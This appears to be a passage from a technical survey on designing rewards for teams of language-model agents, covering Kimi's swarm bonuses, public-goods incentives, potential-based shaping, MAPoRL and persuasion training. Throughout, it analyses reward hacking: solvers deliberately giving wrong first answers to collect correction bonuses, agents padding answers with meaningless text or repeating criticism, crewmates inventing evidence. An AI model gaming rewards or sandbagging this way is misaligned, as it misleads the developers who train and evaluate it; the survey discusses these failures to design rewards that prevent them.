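These gains cannot be credited to the collaboration bonus. DeepSeek gives no formula or weight for it and reports no run without it. The improvement could have come from the task score, the latency penalty or practice with the team's tools. DeepSeek also calls the results preliminary, because they compare the strongest team setup it observed with the strongest single-agent baseline available. A deadline limits time but not computation, so a team can use many more tokens than one agent. DeepSeek did not compare the team with several agents working independently.

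### Kimi's agent swarm

Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, has described its bonuses in more detail. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) covers the training of a lead agent, or orchestrator, that creates helpers and gives them tasks to do in parallel. Its reward is

r = r_perf + λ₁·r_parallel + λ₂·r_finish,

where r_perf scores the final result and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights.

The second term rewards the lead for creating helpers. It addresses what the Kimi team calls serial collapse, in which the lead falls back on doing everything itself. But this reward creates another problem, spurious parallelism, in which the lead creates many helpers without dividing the task meaningfully. The third term therefore rewards the share of assigned subtasks that the helpers finish.

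A high finish rate is some evidence of sensible delegation, since helpers are more likely to finish tasks that are clear and feasible. But a lead could also raise the rate by assigning trivial tasks, and a finished subtask can be wrong or irrelevant to the answer. The Kimi team limits these problems by reducing both weights to zero during training. According to Kimi's announcement of the model, this encourages parallel work early on and gradually shifts the focus to task success.

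The helpers are frozen copies of earlier versions of the model, so the trainer doesn't have to divide credit between them and the lead, but they can't learn to write more useful reports. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) trains both roles on the same rollouts. The lead's advantage comes from the team's result, while a separate judge assesses each helper's report to decide how that result should affect the helper.

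The Kimi team also encouraged delegation without paying for it. It wrote training tasks that one agent would struggle to finish within its step limit, such as searching many independent sources or downloading large numbers of files. The prompts never told the model to use helpers. It measured the limit in critical steps, which count only the slowest helper at each stage:

critical steps = Σₜ (steps by the lead + steps by the slowest helper).

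Suppose a lead takes one step to divide 50 steps of searching among three helpers. If they get 30, 10 and 10 steps, the stage counts as 31 critical steps. If they get 17, 17 and 16, it counts as 18. The lead therefore gains more by balancing the work than by creating extra helpers, though an extra helper that finishes early still adds no critical steps.

On WideSearch, a test of collecting many facts from the web, the trained swarm scored 79.0% against 72.7% for the same model working alone, and reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts, it scored 78.4% against 60.6%. Most of the BrowseComp gain probably came from managing long records of work, because the single agent scored 74.9% when it could discard its record and continue, only 3.5 points below the swarm. These comparisons are with single agents, so they do not measure how much either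 bonus contributed. Zhang also notes that Moonshot has not published enough for others to reproduce the training.

Another test suggests that K2.5 uses more parallel helpers than it needs. *SwarmBench* (2026) compared how many helpers different models ran at once with how much time this saved. K2.5 ran the most helpers at once, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved at least as much time with slightly fewer. This is consistent with a habit left over from the bonus, but Qwen3.5 also ran unusually many helpers, so the bonus may not be the cause.

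Later Kimi models use larger swarms. K2.6, released in April 2026, can direct 300 helpers over 4,000 steps, up from 100 and 1,500, and can reassign a task when a helper fails or stalls. Its swarm scored 86.3% on BrowseComp, compared with 83.2% for the model alone with the same method of discarding old records. The swarm's lead is about the same as in K2.5, so most of the improvement came from a better underlying model. The service now runs on K3, a model from July 2026, and Kimi's *Agent Swarm* page still gives the same name for the training method. Neither the K2.6 nor the K3 announcement describes a change to the reward.

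### Making contribution worthwhile

Rewards for delegating address a lead agent that works alone, but an agent may also leave the work to others. *Everyone Contributes!* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) approaches this second problem through the public goods game, a model from economics in which each player bears the full cost of contributing but shares the benefit with everyone.

In their method, MAC-SPGG, the agents work in sequence. Each one sees what the previous agent wrote, or everything written so far, and adds its own contribution. The last agent's answer is the team's answer. Agent *i* receives

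R_i = −ℓ_i + (ρ/n)·C − P·[C < B] + γ_c·(c_i/B)·C.

The first three terms come from the usual public goods game. The agent loses ℓ_i, for instance for the tokens it uses, and gets an equal share of the benefit from the team's score C, where *n* is the number of agents and ρ sets the size of the benefit. It also loses P if the team's score is below a threshold B. The last term is the bonus, which has weight γ_c and grows with both the agent's own score c_i and the team's score.

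A simplified example with three agents, ρ = 1.5 and no penalty P shows what the bonus does. Each unit of effort takes 1 from an agent's reward and adds 1 to both its own score and the team's. Without the bonus, the agent gets back only 0.5, so it does best by contributing nothing, even though the three agents together gain 1.5.

With the bonus set at γ_c = 0.6, suppose the agents contribute equally. If they just reach the threshold, a little more effort returns 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 1.3 per unit, which is more than the unit put in. If they are only halfway there, it returns 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.9, which is less. The bonus is weakest when the team is furthest below the threshold, so whether it makes contributing worthwhile depends on the parameters.

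Liang and colleagues prove that the game has exactly one subgame perfect Nash equilibrium, and that every agent makes an effort in it. In such an equilibrium, no agent could do better at any point in the sequence by changing only its own strategy. The proof assumes that every agent's score is above some positive minimum and that each further improvement in quality takes more effort than the last.

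The second assumption is questionable for language models. Liang and colleagues defend it by noting that the computation needed to run a model grows faster than the length of its text, but a longer answer is not always a better one. The theorem also concerns players that choose their best strategy, while training only makes a model repeat what scored well in its rollouts. In the paper's tests on coding, general knowledge, mathematics and language tasks, trained teams beat single agents and other cooperative methods. This is good evidence for the method as a whole, but the agents could have improved without playing the equilibrium.

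The bonus also rewards a good contribution more directly than good use of a partner's work. An agent in the middle of the sequence can raise c_i by ignoring its predecessor and answering the question well itself. Preventing this requires a reward that depends on how the agent handled its partner's output.

### Fading the bonus and pricing time

The Kimi team reduces the bonus to zero during training, so by the end the agents earn nothing for delegation itself. Suppose the trainer in the earlier example lowers the bonus steadily from 0.10 to 0 over 100 updates. After update 60, the bonus is smaller than the 0.04 latency penalty, so useless delegation starts to lower the agents' total reward.

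The model might still keep the habit. If it delegates in 99% of rollouts by then, only 15% of groups of 16 include a rollout without delegation, which is the original problem in reverse. The difference it has to learn from is also small, at 0.04. With a 60% success rate, it would take roughly 1,200 rollouts of each kind for that difference to reach two standard errors. A trainer would probably do better to start reducing the bonus while the model still works alone fairly often.

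Penalizing the cost of delegation can also discourage waste. *E³-Orch* (2026) trains a lead agent with frozen helpers and rewards it for task performance, low cost and complete plans, meaning well-formed plans that the helpers can carry out. The completeness term rewards a property of the plan, whereas Kimi's second term rewards creating helpers. Penalizing the whole team's token use, as Jha and colleagues did, would also discourage idle parallel helpers, which a latency penalty alone does not.

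The latency penalty has to match the tradeoff the developer wants. A penalty of 0.04 means the developer would accept a 4-point drop in the success rate to avoid the delay. If the penalty is too high, the model goes back to working alone.

### Potential-based shaping

There is a way to add a bonus that provably leaves the best behaviour unchanged. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell proposed giving each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and adding

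F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward whenever the agent moves from state *s* to state *s′*, where γ is the usual discount. The agent gains when the potential rises and pays when it falls.

Over a whole rollout of T steps, the intermediate potentials cancel. The total added reward, with discounting, is

γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(first state).

If the potential is always zero at the end, only −Φ(first state) remains. The agent cannot affect that number, so whichever policy was best before is still best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any added reward without this form changes which policy is best in at least one environment.

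To write a participation bonus in this form, let the potential be 0.10 while a helper is working and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. The lead gains 0.10 when it creates the helper and loses 0.10 when the helper finishes. Useless delegation now reduces the lead's total reward by 0.04, as it should. The ordinary bonus fails the theorem's condition because the lead keeps the 0.10.

*ViStep-RL* (2026) applies a related idea to a single agent that works with images. It rewards each step for the change in a score for verified subgoals, minus a penalty for errors. If the agent reaches a subgoal at step 5 of 20 and keeps it, this method rewards the subgoal once, whereas rewarding the current state at every step would count it 16 times. Because the final score is not zero, the rewards add up to the progress made, which suits tasks where partial progress is valuable in itself. A team version could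 reward completing part of the task but not further messages about it.

The guarantee covers which policy is best, but not whether training will find it. Potential-based shaping would not help many of the methods used with language models. GRPO, for example, usually adds up the reward for each rollout and compares rollouts that start from the same prompt. If there is no discounting and the final potential is zero, shaping adds the same constant to every total, and subtracting the mean removes it. The model then learns exactly what it would have learned without shaping, so a lead agent that never delegates would get no extra incentive to start. Shaping can help methods that learn from the reward at each step, because an early gain can draw the agent towards a choice before it has seen the final result.

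Devlin and Kudenko (2011) extended the theorem to several agents in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proving that shaping leaves the set of Nash equilibria unchanged. But a game can have several equilibria, and their experiments showed that shaping can affect which one the agents reach, because it changes what they try during training.

The same guarantee makes shaping a poor way to prevent free riding. If leaving the work to a partner is an equilibrium under the original reward, it is still one after shaping. The bonus in MAC-SPGG is useful because it changes the equilibrium, so whoever designs such a bonus has to get the new incentives right without that guarantee.

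## Rewarding agents for accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones

To pay an agent for using its partner's output correctly, a trainer has to know what the agent did with the output and also who was right. When a solver and an adviser disagree and one of them is right, there are four cases:

| Who was right | Solver accepts the advice | Solver rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Only the adviser | Corrected | Missed a correction |
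| Only the solver | Misled | Kept a right answer |

If both are wrong, only a new answer can help.

### What each case should pay

In the earlier example of 100 tasks, only the adviser is right on 28, only the solver on 18, and they give different wrong answers on 12. Always accepting the advice gives 70% accuracy, and perfect judgement gives 88%.

Suppose the trainer adds a bonus *b* whenever the solver switches to the adviser's answer. A solver that always accepts will switch in all 58 tasks where the answers differ and get an average reward of 0.70 + 0.58*b*. A solver with perfect judgement will switch only in the 28 tasks where it should and average 0.88 + 0.28*b*. If *b* is greater than 0.6, the solver that always accepts gets the higher reward.

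A smaller bonus also does harm, because solvers are often unsure. With a bonus of 0.2, a solver raises its expected reward by switching from an answer it rates 55% likely to be right to one it rates 40% likely.

Rewarding only switches from a wrong answer to a right one fixes this for a solver with perfect judgement. Both strategies earn a bonus of 0.28*b*, so perfect judgement still leads by 0.18. But real solvers make mistakes. A solver that accepts 80% of right corrections, and keeps its own right answer half the time when its partner offers a wrong one, scores 73.4%. It earns 0.734 + 0.224*b*, while always accepting earns 0.70 + 0.28*b*, which is more once *b* exceeds about 0.6. If keeping a right answer earns the same bonus, the solver with partial judgement earns 0.734 + 0.314*b* and stays ahead whatever the size of the bonus.

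Rewarding a solver only for keeping right answers has the opposite effect. Once the bonus exceeds 0.56, a solver that can't tell good advice from bad would get more reward by rejecting all advice, although its accuracy would fall from 70% to 60%.

These results follow from a simple rule. Let G be how much more the solver earns by accepting than by rejecting when only the adviser is right, and H how much more it earns by rejecting than by accepting when only the solver is right. If the solver gives these situations probabilities *p* and *q*, it does best to accept when

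*p*·G > *q*·H.

When G and H are equal, this choice also gives the highest accuracy. Otherwise, the reward encourages the solver to accept its partner's answers too often or too rarely.

*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) rewards an agent with half the sum of its improvement and its new score. The agent gets 1 for correcting a wrong answer, 0.5 for keeping a right one, 0 for missing a correction and −0.5 for being misled. A right final answer therefore earns 1 more than a wrong one, whether the first answer was right or wrong. The paper rejects a reward for improvement alone because an agent that keeps a right answer would get nothing. However, that reward would leave the difference at 1, since being misled would earn −1. Once the first answer is fixed, subtracting its score changes the reward for every option by the same amount.

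The subtraction does matter if training also shapes the first answer. A solver that can answer correctly can instead give a wrong answer first, then collect the bonus for accepting the correction. If its first answer is always wrong, it can collect 0.70*b* instead of 0.28*b*, and it loses no accuracy if it can switch to the correct answer it withheld when the adviser is wrong. Training can produce this behavior without planning by the model, because it reinforces whatever earned more reward.

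A large enough separate reward *w* for a right first answer keeps the solver from spoiling that answer on purpose. On a task the solver can do, an honest first answer earns *w*, while a spoiled one earns the bonus *b* only if the adviser is right, which happens 70% of the time. Answering honestly therefore earns more on average when *w* exceeds 0.7*b*. If the bonus also covers corrections that the solver makes without help, *w* has to exceed *b*.

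### MAPoRL

Park and colleagues rewarded agents both for their answers and for how they changed them. In the main experiments, two copies of the 3.4-billion-parameter model Phi-3-mini discussed each problem over three turns during training, and teams of three took the tests. The tasks were school mathematics and ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another. The researchers trained only the turns after the first answers, so the agents could not learn to make those answers worse.

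The score for each answer came from a verifier, a second model trained to estimate the probability that an answer is right. To build it, the researchers had a language model write up to 100 solutions to each problem, labelled them using the known answers, and balanced the numbers of right and wrong examples. The verifier judged 91% of mathematics answers and 92% of ANLI answers correctly.

An agent's reward for its answer in turn *t* also depends on what happens afterwards:

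R = [v(t) + γ·v̄(t+1) + γ²·v̄(t+2) + …] / [1 + γ + γ² + …].

Here v(t) is the verifier's score for the agent's own answer, v̄ is the average score of all the agents' answers in a later turn, and γ is the discount. Suppose an agent's second-turn answer scores 0.2, but the agents' answers average 0.8 in the third and last turn. Without discounting, the agent gets (0.2 + 0.8)/2 = 0.5, so a wrong answer that helps the others can still earn a reward. The agent gets this credit even if the others would have improved without its help.

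Park and colleagues added incentives for revising answers well, which depend on whether most of the agents were right before the revision:

| Change in the agent's answer | Most were right | Most were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong to right | +α₁ | +α₀ |
| Right to wrong | −α₁ | −α₀ |

If the two weights are equal, an agent can't profit by abandoning a right answer and later returning to it, because it loses and regains the same amount. An agent also gains reward when the majority moves from wrong to right after its message, and loses reward when the majority moves from right to wrong. This gain or loss is weighted by β₁ if the agent itself was right and by β₀ if it was wrong.

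They tested these weights in two-turn discussions by raising one at a time from 0 to 2. Raising α₁ had the clearest effect. The share of cases in which an agent abandoned a right answer while the majority was right fell from 5.3% to 2.7%. The share in which an agent switched from a wrong answer to a right one while the majority was right also fell slightly, from 22.9% to 21.9%. The incentive therefore helped by preventing mistakes, but it did not make agents more open to correct information, which was also its purpose.

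Raising α₀, which rewards correcting an answer against a wrong majority, improved the matching measure by only 2.6%. Rewarding agents for persuading others of right answers did not help. The researchers credit β₀ with a 17.2% improvement, but the underlying change was only from 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points. Raising all four weights together in three-turn discussions gave modest gains, so most of MAPoRL's benefit seems to come from the verifier's scores.

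The training improved discussion. A team trained on ANLI went from 67.7% to 72.0% on mathematics over three turns, while the untrained team fell to 64.0%. A team trained on mathematics went from 48.2% to 50.7% on ANLI, while the untrained team fell to 46.8%. Without discussion, the trained models did no better than the original model, so the gain came from how they used other agents' answers.

Pairing Phi-3 with a different model, either Qwen2.5-3B or Llama-3-8B, also worked. When the researchers instead fine-tuned a model to imitate the best 1,280 of 12,800 discussions, third-turn accuracy fell to 52.5%, about 11 points below the untrained team. Successful discussions include few of the bad decisions that a model has to learn to avoid.

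It is less certain what the agents learned from the reward, because their prompts included the verifier's score for every answer. They may have learned mainly to follow the scores, a habit that would also transfer easily from language to mathematics. Comparing them with a team that always adopts the highest-scoring answer would help test this.

### The case for training both sides

The game that Park and colleagues use to support joint training is easiest to analyse with two agents and two turns. In each turn, an agent earns R_ind for working independently or a smaller amount, R_col, for offering a tentative idea. If both offer ideas in the first turn, each earns R_syn = 1 in the second. Offering an idea in the last turn cannot lead to a later reward, so only the choice in the first turn matters.

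If the partner offers an idea with probability π, the agent should do the same when

π·(R_syn − R_ind) ≥ R_ind − R_col.

The left side is the expected gain and the right side is the immediate loss. With R_ind = 0.5 and R_col = 0.3, the agent should cooperate if its partner cooperates at least 40% of the time. An agent trained with a frozen partner that cooperates less often than that learns to work independently.

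When both agents adapt, with a small reward for keeping their choices varied, they settle on cooperation if

R_syn > 3R_ind − 2R_col.

That condition holds here, since 1 is greater than 0.9, but it is almost the same as the condition for facing a partner that cooperates exactly half the time. So in this two-turn game, joint training beats training with a frozen partner only if that partner cooperates less than half the time. A frozen partner that cooperates 80% of the time would encourage cooperation in more situations than joint training does. Joint training had a wider advantage in the longer games Park and colleagues simulated. The argument is a good reason to choose training partners carefully, but it doesn't rule out frozen ones.

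### Persuasion-balanced training

In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained models on pairs of better and worse replies instead of giving each reply a numerical reward. Their method, persuasion-balanced training, covers both accepting a partner's right answers and rejecting wrong ones.

The pairs come from branching discussions of trivia questions between two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Both models first answer independently, because otherwise the second tends to copy the first. They then discuss the question for up to four turns in total. At each turn, different prompts produce different replies. Some tell the model to persuade by logic, emotion or credibility, and others tell it to be receptive or resistant. Each reply starts a new branch, which ends when the models agree.

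A reply scores one point if its answer is right, plus one point for each right reply that follows from it. Suppose a model has the right answer and its partner proposes a wrong one. If the model keeps its answer and two right replies follow, its reply scores 3. If it accepts the wrong answer and one right reply follows, its reply scores 1. The first reply becomes the preferred one. A reply that only says "I disagree" can also score well if it leads to right answers later.

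The researchers kept pairs in which the two replies gave different answers. Examples of resistance outnumbered examples of acceptance, so they dropped some to balance the two. They then fine-tuned models on the preferred replies and trained them to make each preferred reply more likely relative to the worse one.

They also trained versions on only one kind of example. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-70B on discussions where a wrong partner challenges a right answer or a right partner challenges a wrong one. The last column shows the accuracy calculated from both rates with the formula in the solver-and-adviser example, 42 + 28*a* + 18*k*. All figures are percentages.

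| Training | Keeps its right answer (*k*) | Accepts a right correction (*a*) | Accuracy in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 61.5 | 69.0 |
| Acceptance only | 41.7 | 66.2 | 68.0 |
| Resistance only | 50.7 | 13.7 | 55.0 |
| Balanced | 80.4 | 68.7 | 75.7 |

Training a model only to resist its partner, or only to accept corrections, fails because the model never has to compare the answers. If every training example rewards resistance, disagreeing with everything fits the data perfectly. In the 8-billion-parameter model, resistance-only training raised the rate of keeping right answers from 27% to 55% but cut the rate of accepting corrections from 59% to 19%. Resistance-only training didn't improve resistance in the larger model, because in some training runs the model learned to refuse to answer at all. Balanced training made the larger model better at both keeping right answers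 and accepting corrections, even though the training discussions came from much smaller models.

The balanced model also stayed accurate when it was challenged without an argument. When the researchers asked the original 70-billion-parameter model whether it was sure, its accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1%. After balanced training, accuracy stayed at about 73%.

When a strong and a weak model worked as a team, their accuracy depended on which one spoke first. The model that speaks first is also the first to read its partner's answer, so it is the first that its partner can persuade. The untrained team was 8.7 points less accurate on trivia when the strong model spoke first. Giving the strong model balanced training reduced this loss to about 2 points and raised average accuracy across the two orders from 71.7% to 74.2%. On StrategyQA, a test of commonsense reasoning, the training left the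 team's best result unchanged but cut the difference between the orders from 5.3 points to 0.8.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict 96% of the trained model's decisions about whether to switch answers from the probabilities it gave to the two answers. The confidence of its partner's wording had no significant effect. The model had learned to choose the answer it found more plausible. This is sensible for trivia, where a model may recognise an answer it failed to recall, but less useful when a surprising answer is right and the model has to follow the argument to see why.

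### Practising on disagreements

An outcome-only reward already encourages a model to accept right advice and reject wrong advice, so the model might learn good judgement just by practising on disagreements. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this. The model answers a question several times, reads two of its own answers, usually ones that disagree, and answers again. Right answers receive +1 and wrong ones −1, with no bonus for using either of the answers it read.

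The researchers then had five copies of the 8-billion-parameter model discuss problems from four mathematics tests. After ordinary training, the copies' majority vote averaged 54.2% before discussion and 53.6% after it. After practice on disagreements, it averaged 56.7% before and 61.6% after.

More rounds of discussion eventually made the results worse on most of these tests. As the agents read one another's work, they start to make the same mistakes, which makes a vote among them less useful. *Learning from Self-Debate* estimates the effective number of independent votes as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between their answers. With a correlation of 0.5, five agents count as about 1.7 independent votes.

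A poor choice of training partners can also teach blind copying. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) trained small models with one partner that was always right and another that was always wrong. When the researchers made both partners wrong, one model's accuracy on mathematics fell from 73.0% to 5.4%. The same model scored 64.9% when trained to work alone. Training with the two partners had always provided a right answer to copy, so the model had little reason to solve the problems itself. Training needs to include tasks where both answers are wrong, like the 12 in the example.

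Zhou and colleagues also tried rewarding the model for identifying the reliable partner from five earlier rounds. When the model could see the partners' current answers as it chose, it learned to exploit clues in them, and accuracy fell from 73.0% to 62.2%. When it had to choose before seeing those answers, accuracy rose to 81.1%, compared with 75.7% for the same two-step process without the extra reward. A partner's record is useful evidence, but a reliable partner can still give a wrong answer.

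*Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026) combined practice on disagreements with a use reward that covers all four cases. One model answers a question, acts as a critic by writing the strongest case it can against its own answer, rules on whether the critic's answer is right, and answers again. The critic argues against every answer without knowing whether that answer is right. The critic runs on the same weights, so its criticism changes as the model trains. Only the answers and rulings are rewarded, so the critic gets no reward for making a weak case.

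The reward has four main parts:

- The model gets 1 for a right first answer and 1 for a right final answer.
- It gets 0.4 for correctly ruling whether the critic's answer is right.
- It loses 0.5 for giving up a right answer, and also for rejecting a right correction and staying wrong.
- The credit for a right final answer doubles if both the first answer and the critic's were wrong.

If the ruling matches the decision, a model that starts out right earns 2.4 for keeping its answer and 0.5 for adopting a wrong one. A model that starts out wrong earns 1.4 for accepting a right correction and −0.5 for rejecting it. In both cases the right choice earns 1.9 more than the wrong one, so the reward favours neither deference nor stubbornness. A model that deliberately spoils a right first answer loses 1 point. The doubled credit makes up for that loss only if the critic is also wrong, so the model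 can at best break even.

The researchers tested the trained models on 327 questions, each with challenges from 17 sources, most of them other models. The final accuracy of Qwen3-8B rose from 63.5% to 75.8%, and that of Gemma-2 9B rose from 52.1% to 67.4%. Qwen3-8B kept 88.9% of its right answers when challenged, up from 53.3%. But the models also accepted right corrections less often. For Qwen3-8B, the rate fell from 84.1% to 53.3%.

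This trade was worthwhile because wrong challenges to right answers were about three times as common as right challenges to wrong ones. But with the adviser in the running example, who is right more often than the solver, the original model's rates would give a final accuracy of 75.1%, and the trained model's only 72.9%. Similarly, after challenges from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the strongest challengers, the trained Gemma model's final accuracy was 72.3%, compared with 76.3% for the original. The trained Qwen model still did better than the original Qwen model against the same challenger.

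Even so, the models had learned more than stubbornness. A model that decides without regard to who is right has an odds ratio of 1, where

odds ratio = [*k*/(1 − *k*)] × [*a*/(1 − *a*)].

The ratio rose from 6.0 to 9.1 for Qwen and from 4.6 to 10.6 for Gemma. When the researchers gave the original and trained models identical first answers and challenges, the trained models' final answers were correct 6 to 14 percentage points more often. The trained models still rarely found a correct answer when both existing ones were wrong. Qwen succeeded in 4.3% of those cases, up from 3.5% before training, despite the doubled reward.

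Rewarding only the first answer gave a final accuracy of 60.6%. Rewarding right final answers as well gave 68.2%, and the full reward gave 72.2%. This suggests that about two thirds of the improvement came from rewarding right answers after a challenge, and the rest from the use reward and the required ruling. The penalties and doubled credit didn't help without the ruling, giving 59.9%. Each figure comes from one training run.

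In a separate comparison with three runs each, requiring the model to rule on the critic's answer gave 70.5% without a reward for correct rulings and 73.5% with one. Requiring an explicit ruling seems to matter at least as much as rewarding correct ones.

Raising the penalty for rejecting a right correction from 0.5 to 2 made the model accept right corrections more often (by 6.5 points) and keep right answers less often (by 5.3 points), as the rule with G and H predicts. A trainer can set the penalties to suit the partners an agent is likely to have, but this doesn't improve the agent's judgement.

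### When the judge of correctness is wrong

All of these methods need a way to tell right answers from wrong ones during training. Abbasloo and Cheng, like Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, used questions with known answers, and the models they trained can work without a judge afterwards. Park and colleagues' verifier could score answers to questions without written solutions, but their agents also used its scores during discussions.

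A verifier's mistake can reverse a use reward. If the verifier marks wrong advice as right, it penalizes the solver for rejecting that advice. Random mistakes are manageable. If the verifier is right 91% of the time, the average difference in reward between good and bad decisions shrinks to 0.91 − 0.09 = 0.82 of its true size, and detecting it takes about 1.5 times as many rollouts.

High accuracy is less reassuring on hard tasks. If only 20% of the answers are right and the verifier judges both right and wrong answers with 91% accuracy, it will correctly approve 18.2% of all answers and wrongly approve 7.2%, so more than a quarter of the answers it approves will be wrong.

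Systematic mistakes are worse, because training reinforces whatever the verifier overrates. Park and colleagues' agents learned to write very short answers with little reasoning. When the researchers set a minimum length, agents working on ANLI filled it with meaningless text. Others repeated words or added text after the final answer. The researchers greatly reduced these behaviors with specific penalties and a separate check for real reasoning, but each fix addresses only a behavior that someone has already noticed.

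Work on single models shows that a model can earn high rewards while getting worse at its task. *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024) describes a model trained on arithmetic puzzles with rewards from a learned scorer, without the usual limits on how far training could change it. Its performance quickly fell to zero while many of its wrong answers earned high scores. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that raised its score for good criticism by repeating the same criticism, while its reward for the right outcome declined. An adviser rewarded for the quality of its comments could learn to do the same.

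Even with a perfect judge, a bonus can cause trouble if an agent can earn it without solving the task. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a training run in which bonuses for good behaviour kept the total reward rising while accuracy fell. Its remedy is to give the bonuses only when the final answer is right. A solver with an adviser then earns nothing for adopting wrong advice, but it can still give a wrong first answer on purpose and earn the bonus by switching to the adviser's right one.

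Rewarding only right final answers also gives nothing to a solver that correctly rejects wrong advice but can't solve the problem itself. *MRC-MMAgent* (2026) addresses this with partial credit. One agent answers a question about an image, and another, the inspector, either approves the answer or sends it back for more work. The inspector gets full credit for approving a right answer or for sending back a wrong one that is then corrected. It gets partial credit for sending back a wrong answer that the correction fails to fix.

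## Rewarding agents for sharing, requesting and using information

Rewards for accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones suit tasks where both agents already have an answer. In other tasks, each agent has facts its partners lack, and no agent can work out the answer alone. To succeed, an agent must obtain a fact and pass it on, and a partner must act on it.

Researchers rewarded this kind of exchange before language models worked in teams. Graesser, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, trained small neural networks to play a picture game in pairs. Each network received a random half of an image containing one coloured shape and chose the matching caption from ten options. It then exchanged short binary messages with its partner and chose again. In about 83% of the images, the shape was visible to only one of the two networks.

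Rewarding correct guesses after the messages worked better than rewarding those before, and adding the partner's reward to each network's own helped further. Rewarding improvement, the score after the messages minus the score before, worked best. An agent can exploit this reward by making its first guess worse. Graesser and colleagues largely avoided this by using the reward to train only the messages, while ordinary supervised learning trained both guesses towards the right caption. Subtracting the first score probably helped by removing credit for images the networks could already caption without messages.

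### When a fact never reaches the agent that needs it

Language models often fail to tell their partners what they know. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested this with HiddenBench, a set of 65 group decisions based on experiments in social psychology. In one, four agents choose whether to evacuate people to a town reached by a tunnel, a city reached by a bridge, or a hill. The facts all four know favour the town or the city. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. Together, these facts rule out the bridge. The other two agents know that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel and that a fire has blocked the truck, which rules out the tunnel. The team must combine all these facts to see that it should choose the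 hill.

Across 15 models, teams chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single agent that had all the facts. On a subset of 18 tasks, teams of GPT-4.1 agents scored 3.7%. When the researchers made every agent disclose everything at the start, the score rose to 92.6%, so the models could use the facts once they had them.

The same teams also improved without additional training, reaching 80.0% when each agent had to share one or two relevant facts and give a reason why the leading option might be wrong.

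An outcome-only reward is a weak way to teach agents to request, share and use information, because a team can earn it without doing all three. Suppose a question has four possible answers. An agent asks for the fact it needs in 20% of rollouts, its partner replies to half of these requests, and the agent uses half of the replies. All three steps then happen in 5% of rollouts. If the team answers correctly in those and guesses at random in the rest, it succeeds 28.75% of the time, and about 83% of its successes are lucky guesses. Training reinforces whatever the agents did in those lucky rollouts, including not asking. If the partner never replies, asking has no effect on the result, so the agent cannot learn to ask from this reward.

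In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) rewarded the steps more directly. Their agents played a version of Among Us, a game in which crewmates pool what they have seen to identify a hidden impostor. Between messages, the researchers measured the probability each crewmate assigned to the true impostor. The speaker's reward was the change in the sum of these probabilities. If a message raised the probability from 0.25 to 0.50 for each of three crewmates, the speaker earned 0.75. A separate training signal taught the crewmates to identify the impostor from what they had seen and heard.

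Agents trained with the full method won about twice as many games as agents trained on the game's rewards alone. Most of the gain came from the listening training, and relatively little came from the speaking reward. The crewmates also made up evidence. A reward for changing a partner's beliefs is as large for a convincing lie about the right suspect as for a true report.

When all the crewmates learned together, they sometimes won without sharing any information, by staying silent and voting out whoever spoke, who was always the impostor. This strategy won almost every game until the impostor learned to adapt. The researchers prevented it by keeping one crewmate frozen during training.

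### Measuring a message in bits

Chen and colleagues added a truth check by training on a task in which a program has access to every fact. Their method, CoSIR, uses the divided table of ratings described earlier. The table contains ratings of four options on five attributes, each poor (−1), average (0) or good (+1). Teams of two to four agents discuss the ratings in ordinary language for several rounds to find the option with the highest total. In some games, the ratings that everyone can see favour a wrong option, as in HiddenBench.

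An evaluator program calculates how likely each option is to be best, given the ratings that one agent has seen or heard. It treats all complete tables that fit those ratings as equally likely, leaving out tables with a tie for first place. Team surprisal measures how far the agents' information is from identifying the best option:

Φ = −Σᵢ log₂ P(y* | Kᵢ),

where y* is the option that really is best and Kᵢ is the information agent *i* has. An agent adds 2 bits if its information gives the best option a probability of 1/4, 1 bit if the probability is 1/2, and nothing if it is certain. The value of a message is the amount by which Φ would fall if the other agents received it.

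To show the calculation with a smaller table, suppose two options, A and B, are rated on safety and cost, and A is better. Agent 1 knows that A's safety rating is +1. Agents 2 and 3 know nothing, so each starts with a probability of 1/2 for A, or 1 bit of surprisal.

After the listeners hear A's safety rating, three ratings remain unknown, which leaves 27 possible tables. A wins in 17 of them, B wins in 4, and 6 are ties. Excluding ties, the probability that A wins is 17/21, or 81%, which corresponds to 0.305 bits. The message therefore saves each listener 0.695 bits and is worth 1.39 bits in total.

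Chen and colleagues' rules turn this value into a reward. They multiply a statement's value by 0.7, because each listener normally has a 30% chance of missing a message, and subtract 0.01 for the effort of reading it. In the example, the rewards would be:

| Message | Effect on team surprisal (bits) | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 reports that A's safety is +1 | Falls by 1.39 | +0.96 |
| Agent 1 repeats this to partners who already know it | None | −0.01 |
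| Agent 1 makes up a rating of +1 for A's cost | Falls | −0.05 |
| In another game where A is best, agent 1 truthfully reports that A's safety is −1 | Rises by 2.78 | −0.01 |
| Agent 2 asks for A's safety rating | Would fall by 1.39 after a true reply | +1.39 |

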